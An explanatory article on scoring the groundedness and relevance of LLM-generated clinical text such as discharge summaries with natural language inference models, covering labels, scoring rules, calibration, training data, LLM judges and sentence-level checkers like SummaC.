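# Measuring groundedness and relevance of LLM-generated clinical text with natural language inference models

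## What does it mean for a generated clinical text to be grounded and relevant?

Groundedness and relevance are two measures of the quality of computer-generated text based on a patient's records. A discharge summary is well grounded if the records support its statements, and relevant if it contains the information from the records that it should. Researchers can score both with natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one passage follows from another. Computational linguists developed NLI in the 2000s for uses such as question answering and machine translation, and researchers now also apply it to the output of large language models (LLMs).

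Doctors already use such programs for a good deal of routine writing. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of US physicians reported using AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024. They also reported using it for billing codes, charts or visit notes (28%), chart summaries (28%) and draft replies to patients' messages (19%). Several health systems have tools that summarise a patient's chart on request. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) mentions the one built into Epic's record software, Stanford's ChatEHR and Penn Medicine's Chart Hero.

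Checking this output by hand is slow. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 50 doctors checked 450 notes that an LLM had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors read each of the 12,999 sentences in the notes to see whether the transcript supported it. The reviewers also checked 49,590 transcript sentences for clinically relevant information missing from the notes, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found 191 unsupported sentences in the notes (1.47%), or one for about every 68 sentences read.

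Grading a whole summary takes less effort than that, but the effort still adds up. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), physicians took an average of 10 minutes to grade one summary on a nine-item rubric, while an LLM took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote a separate marking scheme for each case, which took a median of 18 minutes and cost $29.50 per scheme, while an LLM wrote one for two cents.

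The length of the records also makes omissions harder to find than unsupported statements, because the checker has to start from the record instead of the short summary. The 5,000 hospital stays that Lin and colleagues studied held 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per stay.

### Premise, hypothesis and the three labels

A program writes a summary, note or answer (the generated text) from clinical documents or a transcript (the source notes). Groundedness is the extent to which the source notes support the statements in the generated text. Many papers call it faithfulness or factual consistency. Relevance, also called completeness or recall, is the extent to which the generated text includes the information it should from the source notes.

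NLI has its own pair of terms. The premise is the passage that a judge, human or machine, takes as given. The hypothesis is the passage that the judge tests against it. There are three possible labels:

- Entailment: the hypothesis follows from the premise.
- Contradiction: the hypothesis conflicts with the premise.
- Neutral: the premise neither supports the hypothesis nor rules it out.

"Follows from" is looser here than in logic. In *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, which describes a competition for entailment software, Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) counted a hypothesis as entailed if a human reader with ordinary knowledge of language and the world could infer from the premise that it is most likely true. But the whole hypothesis had to follow, so a single unsupported detail meant that it was not entailed. In one of their examples, an Italian campaign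 group asks the government to investigate Sony, which does not entail that the government is investigating Sony. Similarly, a request for a scan in a patient's notes does not entail that anyone performed the scan.

Entailment also runs one way. "Patient has type II diabetes" entails "Patient suffers from a chronic condition", but the second sentence does not entail the first, because the chronic condition could be asthma. Both sentences come from the instructions given to the clinicians who built MedNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs based on real hospital notes (Romanov and Shivade, 2018, *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*). For each premise, the clinicians wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the patient, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions told them to use their medical knowledge, so the "typical reader"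 of a clinical premise is someone with medical training, who can see that raised ALT and AST values mean abnormal liver tests.

Philosophers have criticized a common version of the definition, under which a text entails whatever a typical reader would infer to be most probably true. Korman, Mack and colleagues point out in *Defining Textual Entailment* that anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" could infer "I am reading something right now", which has nothing to do with lions. They propose that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be justified in inferring what the hypothesis asserts from what the text asserts. They also show that entailment is nonmonotonic, meaning that extra text can undo it. "Started doxycycline for pneumonia" supports the statement that the patient has pneumonia, but not if a later entry reads "CT shows pulmonary embolism, no pneumonia". Whether a clinical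 statement is judged to be supported can therefore depend on how much of the record the judge sees.

Even doctors do not always agree on the labels. Two radiologists labelled the same 552 pairs for Romanov and Shivade and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Most of their disagreements were between "definitely true" and "maybe true", with one doctor considering what generally holds and the other an exception, such as a patient who might be lying or pregnant. Giampiccolo and colleagues had a similar problem with everyday text and discarded 19.2% of their test pairs because annotators disagreed, usually over a hypothesis that was more specific than its premise. Since people do not always agree on whether a pair is entailment or neutral, any score that relies on this distinction will have some of the same uncertainty.

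The two failing labels, contradiction and neutral, correspond to two kinds of hallucination, which is content that an LLM makes up or gets wrong. *NLI to the Rescue*, by Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya, treats the source document as the premise and its summary as the hypothesis. A contradiction is an intrinsic hallucination, which conflicts with the source, and a neutral label marks an extrinsic hallucination, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. The paper uses news articles, but the distinction also applies to clinical summaries. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked reviewers to describe the errors in summaries by GPT-4. The errors included two inaccurate examination findings. In one, the summary reported an eye-movement examination for vertigo as positive when it was negative,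 which is a contradiction. In eleven cases, the summary added outpatient follow-up, for instance with rheumatology and neurology, that the original note never mentioned, and these additions would be labelled neutral.

### A small worked example

Suppose the source notes for one patient consist of five sentences:

- S1: "Admitted with pneumonia."
- S2: "Allergic to penicillin."
- S3: "Given doxycycline 100 mg daily."
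- S4: "No chest pain."
- S5: "Repeat chest X-ray in six weeks."

From these, an LLM writes a summary of four sentences:

- G1: "The patient was admitted with pneumonia."
- G2: "The patient was given doxycycline."
- G3: "The patient had chest pain."
- G4: "A repeat chest X-ray is due in six weeks."

A reader can label all four generated sentences by eye, using the source as the premise and each sentence as the hypothesis. G1 restates S1, so it is entailed. G2 leaves out the dose and frequency but is also entailed, because a patient who received 100 mg of doxycycline daily did receive doxycycline. The entailment doesn't hold in reverse, because G2 alone gives no reason to believe the dose was 100 mg. G3 contradicts S4, so it is an intrinsic hallucination. G4 follows from S5. None of the four is neutral, but a fifth sentence such as "The patient lives alone" would be, because nothing in the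 notes supports or contradicts it.

None of these labels shows that the summary also leaves out the penicillin allergy, which is probably the fact the next prescriber most needs.

### Groundedness is not truth

Entailment compares one text with another, so it doesn't test whether either is true of the patient. Suppose the allergy in S2 is a mistake because someone wrongly attributed a childhood rash to the drug. A summary that says "The patient is allergic to penicillin" would then be grounded but false. A true sentence can also be ungrounded, as "The patient lives alone" would be if the doctor knew this but never wrote it down.

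Such mistakes in the source are common enough to matter. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that human-written notes contain on average at least one error and four omissions. Records can also contradict themselves, as Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024) observe in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain*, so one sentence may support a statement that another refutes. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) warns that even small inaccuracies can persist when summaries feed into later documentation. This complicates measurement because once a clinician files a summary containing G3, the chest pain is part of the record, and the next summary to mention it will have a source that supports it.

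In their 2024 review, Croxford and colleagues use "groundedness" to mean the quality of the evidence behind a text, and they would mark a text down for poor reasoning or for contradicting scientific consensus. Their "hallucination" criterion, which is whether information follows from the source material, is closer to groundedness in the sense used here.

### Three uses of "relevance"

"Relevance" is harder to define than "groundedness". It can mean that a text covers what matters in the source, leaves out what doesn't, or answers the question someone asked. A text can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

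*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports ten physicians' comments on 147 chart summaries written by GPT-4. The physicians reported missing information 46 times. One summary, for example, didn't mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. They reported irrelevant information 17 times, including a summary for a colonoscopy patient that listed bunions and chicken pox. They reported hallucinated or erroneous information only five times. The tool could process only a little text at once, which probably explains some of the omissions, but the transplant assessment was in a note that the summary drew on.

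The third use applies mostly to chatbots and replies to patients. If the patient in the example writes to ask whether she can take amoxicillin, a form of penicillin, the reply "You were given doxycycline" is grounded but does not answer her question. Croxford and colleagues used a rubric in 2025 that gives separate marks for whether a summary is thorough, succinct and useful.

Unless stated otherwise, "relevance" here has the first meaning, covering what matters in the source. This definition doesn't settle who decides what matters. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, distinguishes transcription, which requires fidelity to what people said, from choosing what the record can safely omit, which requires judgement. That judgement also depends on the reader. Kahl and colleagues note that emergency physicians and primary care physicians look for different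 things in the same chart.

Most of a record does not belong in a summary. When Lin and colleagues had an LLM compare each source sentence with a clinician's written account of the hospital stay, 63.5% of the sentences were irrelevant to the account and only 5.9% appeared in it directly. They therefore ask two questions about each sentence: whether it belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. Entailment can help answer only the second question. A relevance score that treats all source sentences alike will penalise a summary for leaving out unimportant details.

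A summary can also mislead by omission, even when every sentence in it is sound. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that leaving out a pending investigation can make an open question look settled. Without G4, the summary in the example would read as if the pneumonia had resolved.

### How NHS England defines the two terms

A project at NHS England, which runs the health service in England, shows how these definitions work in practice. Its data scientists are helping to develop a tool that drafts discharge summaries. Data governance procedures delayed the use of real records, so they decided to test the tool on invented ones. According to NHS England's *Synthetic Clinical Notes* page, invented records also let them add noise, such as typing errors, abbreviations and contradictory diagnoses, under controlled conditions.

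*A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts with a fictional patient from a population simulator and a reason for admission drawn from a prepared table. An LLM, GPT-4o in the released data, then writes the patient's "journey", a dated series of events such as ward rounds and operations, and one clinical note for each event. The released dataset covers 70 patients with roughly 20 to 50 notes each. Here the source is the event description together with the patient's details, and the generated text is the note.

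Poulett and colleagues define groundedness as how well the note aligns with the event and the patient information, so that it is "factually consistent and logically supported". They define relevance as how well the note captures all the vital information from the same material. Both definitions are close to those above, with relevance used in the first of its three meanings. To score the notes, the team uses an LLM judge, a large language model that grades a text according to written instructions, where others would use an entailment model, a smaller program trained to assign the three NLI labels. The judge marks each note as a whole from 1 to 5 for groundedness, relevance and fluency, so a low mark does not show which sentence was at fault. The team then averages each of the three marks over all the notes.

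The pipeline is also more lenient about additions than an entailment score would be. Before the grading, another LLM, the validator, compares each note with the event and rewrites the note where necessary. The team calls this a check of "faithfulness", but it mainly checks that the note includes every vital detail of the event unaltered, which is mostly relevance in the terms used here. Because the notes are longer than the event descriptions, the team expects them to add clinically realistic detail, and accepts it as long as it is consistent with the event.

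The validator accepts neutral statements and flags contradictions. Suppose the event reads "Ward round: improving on antibiotics" and the note adds a temperature of 37.1°C. An entailment model should label the temperature neutral, and a strict groundedness score would count it against the note. That penalty is right when a hospital summarises a real patient's care, because the temperature was invented. A synthetic patient has no real temperature to get wrong, and the added detail helps make the note useful as test material. Once the discharge tool summarises that note, the 37.1°C is part of the source, and the summary has to agree with it.

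## How does an entailment model turn two passages into a score?

An entailment model is a classifier that takes two passages, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs three probabilities, one each for entailment, neutral and contradiction. A scoring rule then converts these probabilities into a single number or a yes/no answer, which is used as the groundedness or relevance score.

### From two passages to three probabilities

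S3 from the worked example, "Given doxycycline 100 mg daily", can serve as the premise and G2, "The patient was given doxycycline", as the hypothesis. The software joins them into one sequence, with a marker where the premise ends. It splits the sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, then updates these numbers over many layers. At each layer, it updates each token's numbers using those of all the other tokens in both passages. A "no" in the premise can therefore affect how the model represents "chest pain" in the hypothesis. In older models, the passages had less effect on each other's representations. InferSent, one of several that Romanov and Shivade tried on MedNLI, compressed the premise and the hypothesis separately and compared only the results.

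The last layer produces three numbers called logits, one for each label, which can be positive or negative and of any size. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

P(label) = e^(logit of that label) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all three labels

Suppose the logits for the doxycycline pair are 3.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for contradiction. (All logits and probabilities in the worked example are invented.) The exponentials are 20.09, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to about 22.1. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

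Only the differences between the logits affect the probabilities, so logits of 13.0, 10.5 and 9.0 would give the same result. The three probabilities add up to 1 for any input, even a table of blood results unlike anything in the training data.

Computing the score takes one pass through a fairly small network. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a hallucination detector called HallDetect. Its entailment model is a version of DeBERTa with 435 million parameters, which uses less than 1 GB of memory on a graphics card.

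### From three probabilities to one score

The table shows possible outputs for three claims, with the five source sentences together as the premise.

| Claim | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment minus contradiction | Most probable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient was given doxycycline. | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.89 | Entailment |
| The patient lives alone. | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Neutral |
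| The patient had chest pain. | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.92 | −0.89 | Contradiction |

The simplest score is the entailment probability. It separates the supported claim from the neutral and contradicted claims, but gives both of those 0.03, even though a reviewer might want to see the contradicted claim first. Subtracting the contradiction probability, as HallDetect does, separates all three. The neutral claim then scores close to zero because both probabilities are low, and the contradicted claim scores well below zero.

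Subtracting the contradiction probability from the entailment probability can also hide conflicting evidence. Suppose one entry in a record diagnoses pneumonia and a later one rules it out. For the claim "The patient has pneumonia", a model might give 0.48 to entailment and 0.47 to contradiction. The difference is 0.01, the same as for "The patient lives alone", although the record has conflicting evidence on the first claim and no evidence on the second. The entailment probability alone distinguishes the two claims, at 0.48 for the first and 0.03 for the second.

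A third option is to keep only a label. *DOCLENS* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a set of metrics for medical text, treats an entailment model as a function that returns 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a text is the share of its claims that got a 1, which is easy to calculate and explain. But this method gives neutral and contradicted claims the same 0, and with a threshold of 0.5 it also treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 alike.

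The way a tool combines claim scores can cancel the effect of the chosen rule. HallDetect subtracts the geometric mean of the claim scores from 1, so a higher result means more hallucination. With three claims at 0.9 and one neutral claim at 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.29 and the result is 0.71, above HallDetect's threshold of 0.5. An ordinary average would give a result of 0.32, below the threshold. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect gives the whole text the maximum of 1. A neutral claim with probabilities of 0.02 for entailment and 0.03 for contradiction, almost the same as in the table, would therefore affect the result as much as the false chest pain claim.

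### Why 0.9 need not mean nine times in ten

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the claims with an entailment probability of 0.9, about 90% should be supported. Softmax doesn't guarantee this, because it only makes the three numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1.

Entailment models are often overconfident. Even after a model labels nearly all its training pairs correctly, further training can reduce the measured error by pushing the probabilities closer to 0 and 1. The model is then just as confident on new text, where it makes more mistakes. Developers can partly correct this by dividing all the logits by a constant chosen using a labelled sample. With a constant of 2, the entailment probability in the doxycycline example falls from 0.91 to 0.70, and the order of the labels stays the same.

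Calibration also depends on how common each label is. In MedNLI, two-thirds of the hypotheses are neutral or contradicted. In the LLM-written notes that Asgari and colleagues checked, only 1.47% of sentences were unsupported. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on MedNLI and gives a sentence a 0.9 probability of being unsupported, or odds of 9 to 1. The starting odds in MedNLI are 2 to 1, so the model's evidence multiplied them by 4.5. In the notes, the starting odds are about 1 to 67, so the same evidence raises them to about 1 to 15, a 6% chance that the sentence is unsupported.

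This calculation assumes that the model can tell supported from unsupported sentences as well in the notes as in MedNLI, which is probably optimistic. To learn what 0.9 means for its own summaries, a hospital needs reviewers to label the claims in a sample of them. It can then group the claims by the model's probability and compare the probability in each group with the share of claims that the reviewers found supported.

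Confidence can still be informative. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a fact-checking system of the same name on 29,320 claims. The system, which their company sells, combines the answers of three AI models. When the first two models were both highly confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, compared with 78% for calling every claim supported. However, they were both this confident for only a fifth of the claims, and the result measures agreement between two models rather than the calibration of one.

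### Training data

Entailment models learn from pairs of passages that people have labelled. The two best-known general collections are SNLI, with about 570,000 pairs, and MultiNLI, with about 433,000. The premises in SNLI are captions of Flickr photos. Annotators saw a caption without its photo and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. MultiNLI covers more kinds of writing, such as fiction and travel guides.

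Romanov and Shivade followed the SNLI method for MedNLI but used clinicians as annotators, partly because they couldn't send patient records to ordinary crowdworkers. Their premises come from MIMIC-III, a database with the de-identified records of 38,597 patients. The clinicians on the team considered Past Medical History the most informative section of a note, so the researchers used a simple program to find those sections by their headings and another to split them into sentences, then drew a random sample. In a pilot, the clinicians discarded 16 premises with too little content to support any inference. Some had lost their meaning when de-identification removed names and dates.

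Four clinicians wrote three hypotheses for each of 4,683 premises in six weeks. This produced 14,049 pairs: 11,232 for training, 1,395 for development and 1,422 for testing.

MedNLI is about one-fortieth the size of SNLI, so Romanov and Shivade also tried training models on general pairs first and then on clinical ones, and found that this helped. Many models get no clinical training. The one in HallDetect, for example, was trained on five general collections. MedNLI is also limited because most pairs have a label from only one clinician, and because the clinicians wrote the hypotheses to fit given labels, so the wording can reveal the label.

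MedNLI differs most from real use in the length of its texts. Its average premise has 20 tokens and its average hypothesis has 5.8. *FACTEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems. The discharge summaries average 2,253 tokens and the progress notes 1,510, and the longest note has 7,264.

Some models cannot take in the whole of such a note. Many older transformer models used to compare texts accept at most 512 tokens (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026, *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*). If the software cuts off the rest and the penicillin allergy is on the fourth page, a correct statement about the allergy will look neutral.

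An entailment model can miss errors in a long input even when both texts fit within its input limit. Oukelmoun and colleagues gave their model whole news articles of 700–800 words as premises and whole summaries as hypotheses. It flagged only 52% of the summaries that contained hallucinations, although 83% of the summaries it flagged did contain them. HallDetect, which splits up both texts, flagged at least 96% of the summaries with hallucinations, but only 58–64% of its flags were correct. Because both texts were split, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of splitting the article from that of splitting the summary.

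The type of sentence also matters. When Xie and colleagues scored summaries of patients' questions, the entailment model TRUE agreed with GPT-4 much less than it did on clinical notes and radiology reports. They suggest this is because TRUE was trained mainly on statements and is poor at judging whether one question follows from another.

### Asking an LLM for the label

Developers can also prompt an LLM to judge entailment. Under the DOCLENS prompt, the LLM must act as an impartial judge and decide whether a clinical note fully entails each claim in a list. It must answer 1 if the note does, and 0 if the claim contains any information that the note doesn't entail. In the fullest version of the prompt, the LLM must also write an explanation before each answer and return everything in JSON, a format that other software can process.

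The prompt includes a worked example which shows that an explanation can sound reasonable without being a good reason for the label. The note records "1+ pitting edema in lower extremities", which is swelling in the legs. The example gives the claim that both legs are swollen a label of 0, which is defensible because the note doesn't mention both legs. But the example's explanation is that the note doesn't specify whether the swelling is in the upper or lower extremities, which is wrong because the note says lower.

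Asking for explanations and JSON made little difference on MedNLI, where GPT-4 judged 92.8% of pairs correctly without them and 91.8% with them. On 100 difficult pairs from generated clinical notes, on which judges had disagreed, it raised the share of answers that matched a human annotator's from 48% to 66%.

Later studies shortened the prompt. Munnangi and colleagues had almost a million pairs to label, so they asked GPT-4o for only a 0 or 1 in JSON, with no explanation. They tuned the wording on 40 pairs, limited each answer to 25 tokens and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.01. Liu and colleagues reused this prompt with Gemini 2.5 Flash to check clinical notes that LLMs had rephrased.

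A 0 from any of these prompts could mean either neutral or contradicted. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) uses a prompt that asks GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a reason and for the shortest unsupported stretch of the summary, copied exactly, or "none" if there isn't one. Software then converts the answer into a yes/no label. The copied text shows a reviewer where to look, though the prompt requests only the first error.

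### Practical differences between the two kinds of judge

LLMs can process much longer inputs, so a developer can often use a whole note as the premise. LLMs also tend to be more accurate without special training. On MedNLI, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label, Xie and colleagues measured 92.8% accuracy for GPT-4 and 81.9% for TRUE. Clinical training closes most of this gap. In the three-label version of the test, the best model trained on MedNLI scored 86.6%, and GPT-4's highest score was 87.8%.

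LLM judges become expensive over many claims. Munnangi and colleagues paid $10,162.72 to label 987,266 pairs with GPT-4o, or about one cent per pair. Liu and colleagues sometimes needed more than 500 calls to compare one pair of long notes, and limited this part of their study to 25 notes because of the cost. An entailment model has no fee per call, but it may need many passes. HallDetect compares each claim with up to 31 pieces of the source. Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't measure running times, and acknowledge that a single LLM call with the whole source might be competitive.

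Smaller models make patient privacy easier to protect. A hospital can run HallDetect's entailment model on an ordinary graphics card, so the records never have to leave the building. To use a commercial LLM, it needs a service that complies with privacy law (HIPAA in the US). Munnangi and colleagues ran all their models in compliant environments, and warn that many academic groups lack such access to the leading LLMs. Hospitals can also run open LLMs themselves, but small ones may be unreliable judges. Oukelmoun and colleagues tested three models of 7–9 billion parameters in compressed form, asking each to reason step by step about news summaries. The F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.59 for Gemma 2 but only 0.32 for Llama 3.1. HallDetect used the same LLMs only to split summaries into claims, and its F1 stayed between 0.73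 and 0.77.

An entailment model with fixed parameters should give the same probabilities for the same pair every time. An LLM's answers can vary between runs, and the company that hosts it can change or retire the model, which Hobbs and Hinson list as a limitation of their system. An LLM can also fail to give a usable answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash's content moderation blocked 99 of the 2,468 pairs in one of Munnangi and colleagues' tests. Both teams counted unreadable answers as "not supported", so their results don't distinguish formatting errors from hallucinations.

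Only the LLM can explain its label in words, with the risk of error already described. For an entailment model, a tool can show which source passage produced the highest probability. Some checkers are trained to point to their evidence. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes training data that links each sentence of a claim to the sentences that support it in news and encyclopedia articles.

### Checkers in use in 2026

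The main public comparison of checkers is LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark of 29,320 claims that Hobbs and Hinson used. It ranks systems by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two figures: the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. These were the leading published systems on 15 November 2026:

| Model | Company | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
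|---|---|---|---|
| Nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 27 billion | 78.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | Not given | 78.7% |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | Not given | 78.5% |
| Nimble-v4 | Bespoke Labs | 9 billion | 77.8% |

The top five are "decision models", a type that several companies released in 2026. They answer a fixed question with probabilities instead of writing text, so their output resembles an entailment model's, but they are much larger. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 GB of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter. The differences at the top are also too small to mean much, since GauntletScore's 79.5% has a margin of error of about one point either way.

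Recent studies still use general LLMs as judges, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both cheaper models from 2025. Hobbs and Hinson also tested a leading general-purpose LLM, which they don't name, on 2,992 of the claims. Its balanced accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 78.7% and 77.8% for two decision models. It rejected about 80% of the unsupported claims, compared with about 67% for the decision models, but it also accepted fewer of the supported ones. Raising the probability threshold at which a decision model accepts a claim would probably narrow these differences.

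None of the benchmark's 11 datasets consists of clinical notes. The closest in form to a discharge summary may be a set of long news articles with multi-sentence summaries. The six models in the table score only 64–68% on it, while FactCG-DeBERTa-L, a much smaller checker, scores 70.1%. The set has 57 unsupported claims, so different answers on a few of them could change the ranking.

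## Which passage is the premise when groundedness is scored?

To score groundedness, a program uses the source notes as the premise and each claim in the generated text as a hypothesis. A claim passes if a reader who assumes the notes are true would accept it. Munnangi and colleagues use the whole clinical note as the premise for each fact. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) includes a prompt for checking visit notes that uses the consultation transcript as the premise. Under this prompt, "elevated BP" passes if the transcript gives a specific high reading, but details that are merely plausible fail.

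### What goes wrong if the roles are swapped

Entailment is directional, so swapping the two passages changes the result. Suppose the premise is G2, "The patient was given doxycycline", and the hypothesis is the whole five-sentence note. G2 is correct, but it doesn't imply that the patient has a penicillin allergy or needs another X-ray, so the right label is neutral. G1 and G4 get the same label for the same reason, so all three correct claims score 0. Using the whole summary as the premise doesn't help, because only a text that repeated everything in the note would pass, and the summary leaves out the allergy and the dose.

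Swapping the roles can also hide invented content. If the LLM added "The patient had a heart attack" to the summary, the summary would still entail S1, "Admitted with pneumonia", so the addition would not lower the score. Testing source sentences against the summary gives a score called fact recall, which measures how complete the summary is but can't detect hallucinations.

The premise and hypothesis are easy to swap by mistake in software because models differ in which they expect first. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, trained SENTLI, a model that takes the hypothesis before the premise. A developer who assumes the opposite order will still get three normal-looking probabilities and no error message. A quick test is to run a pair in which only one passage entails the other, such as the earlier one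 about type II diabetes and a chronic condition.

Some metrics use a clinician's summary as the premise instead of the source notes. Xie and colleagues, for example, use one called "claim precision" to measure conciseness, assuming that the clinician included only what matters. Such a score can be much lower than groundedness. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 write discharge summaries for 200 hospital stays and split them into 10,417 facts. The earlier notes supported 65% of the facts, while the physicians' own summaries supported only about 40%. More than half of the facts that the notes supported were missing from the physicians' summaries, so a metric with those summaries as the premise would have counted them as errors.

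Dua and colleagues checked the physicians' summaries against the same notes as the LLM's. The notes supported only 18.8% of the facts in the physicians' summaries, a far lower share than for the LLM's. The other facts were not necessarily wrong, because physicians also record decisions they make at discharge and what patients tell them, which the earlier notes may not contain. A groundedness score therefore depends on which notes the checker receives.

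### Fact precision

Most methods score groundedness in four steps:

1. Split the generated text into claims, which may be whole sentences or shorter statements of a single fact. (The choice can change the score.)
2. Select the source passages to check each claim against. If the source is short, this can be all of it.
3. Judge each claim, with the selected passages as the premise.
4. Combine the results into a score for the whole text.

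The simplest combined score is fact precision:

P = (number of generated claims that the source entails) ÷ (number of generated claims)

In the worked example, the source entails G1, G2 and G4 and contradicts G3. Three of the four claims pass, so P = 3/4 = 0.75.

P would be the same if G3 were neutral instead of contradicted. Fact precision also doesn't measure what the summary leaves out. A summary containing only G1 would have a P of 1, so an LLM can raise its score by writing less.

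The score also depends on what counts as a claim. The prompt in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* always counts placeholders such as "Not documented" as supported, because they contain no information about the patient. This is reasonable for each placeholder but can inflate the overall score. If a note makes six clinical claims and the transcript supports three, P is 0.5. Adding six empty fields marked "Not documented" would raise P to 9/12, or 0.75.

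### Mean, minimum or count

Fact precision is a mean of ones and zeros. A tool can also average the entailment probabilities. If these are 0.97, 0.91, 0.03 and 0.95 for G1 to G4, the mean is 0.715. The tool could instead report the minimum, 0.03, which gives the text the score of its worst claim. It could also count the claims below a threshold, which gives one unsupported claim at a threshold of 0.5.

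Any of these would draw attention to G3 in a summary this short, but they can differ a lot for longer summaries. Suppose two LLMs each write a 40-claim summary for a patient whose notes record a penicillin allergy. In Summary A, the notes support 39 claims and contradict one, "No known drug allergies". In Summary B, the notes support 36 claims and don't mention the other four, which are harmless additions such as "The patient lives alone".

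The table also includes a weighted sum from Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*. They used it to choose better and worse summaries for training an LLM. Each supported claim adds 1 point, each contradicted claim subtracts 3 and each claim that the evidence doesn't address subtracts 0.5. (The full formula also rewards length up to a limit and penalises repetition, which would not change the comparison here.)

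| Method | Summary A (one false allergy statement) | Summary B (four harmless additions) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (fact precision) | 0.975 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Number of unsupported claims | 1 | 4 |
| Weighted sum | 36 | 34 |

Summary A has the better mean, although its one error could lead someone to give the patient penicillin. The error also lowers the mean less as the summary gets longer. With 99 supported claims and the same error, the mean would be 0.99. The count doesn't shrink as supported claims are added, but A still does better on it. A also does better on the weighted sum, because its three extra supported claims outweigh the larger penalty for the contradiction. The minimum flags both summaries but doesn't show which is more dangerous.

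None of these methods measures how much harm an error could do. A hospital can partly make up for this by reporting contradicted claims separately and showing them to a reviewer first, whatever the overall score.

The minimum also works poorly on long texts, because one false alarm is enough to fail a good summary. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a fully supported 40-claim summary is 1 − 0.97^40, or about 70%. Real judges can be much less reliable. When the checker used by Liu, Ni and colleagues was fairly confident that the evidence contradicted a claim, it was right only about 29% of the time on their development data, so they relied on differences between whole summaries rather than on single flags.

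### SummaC and AlignScore

Many current methods compare the source and the generated text sentence by sentence, a design that became popular with SummaC, a checker for news summaries. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) noticed in *SummaC* that entailment models did badly when given a whole article and a whole summary. In one example, the model gave a three-sentence summary an entailment probability of 0.91, although nothing in the article supported the last sentence. When they compared the texts sentence by sentence, the last sentence scored no more than 0.04 against any sentence in the article.

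SummaC compares every source sentence with every summary sentence and puts the entailment probabilities in a matrix. This is what it might look like for the worked example, with invented numbers:

| Premise | G1 (pneumonia) | G2 (doxycycline) | G3 (chest pain) | G4 (repeat X-ray) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: Admitted with pneumonia. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| S2: Allergic to penicillin. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
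| S3: Given doxycycline 100 mg daily. | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| S4: No chest pain. | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| S5: Repeat chest X-ray in six weeks. | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Highest in column | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

The zero-shot version of SummaC, which needs no training beyond that of the entailment model, takes the highest value in each column and averages them. The result here is 0.715. The highest value for G3 comes from S1, which has little to do with chest pain. S4, the sentence that contradicts G3, has no effect on the score.

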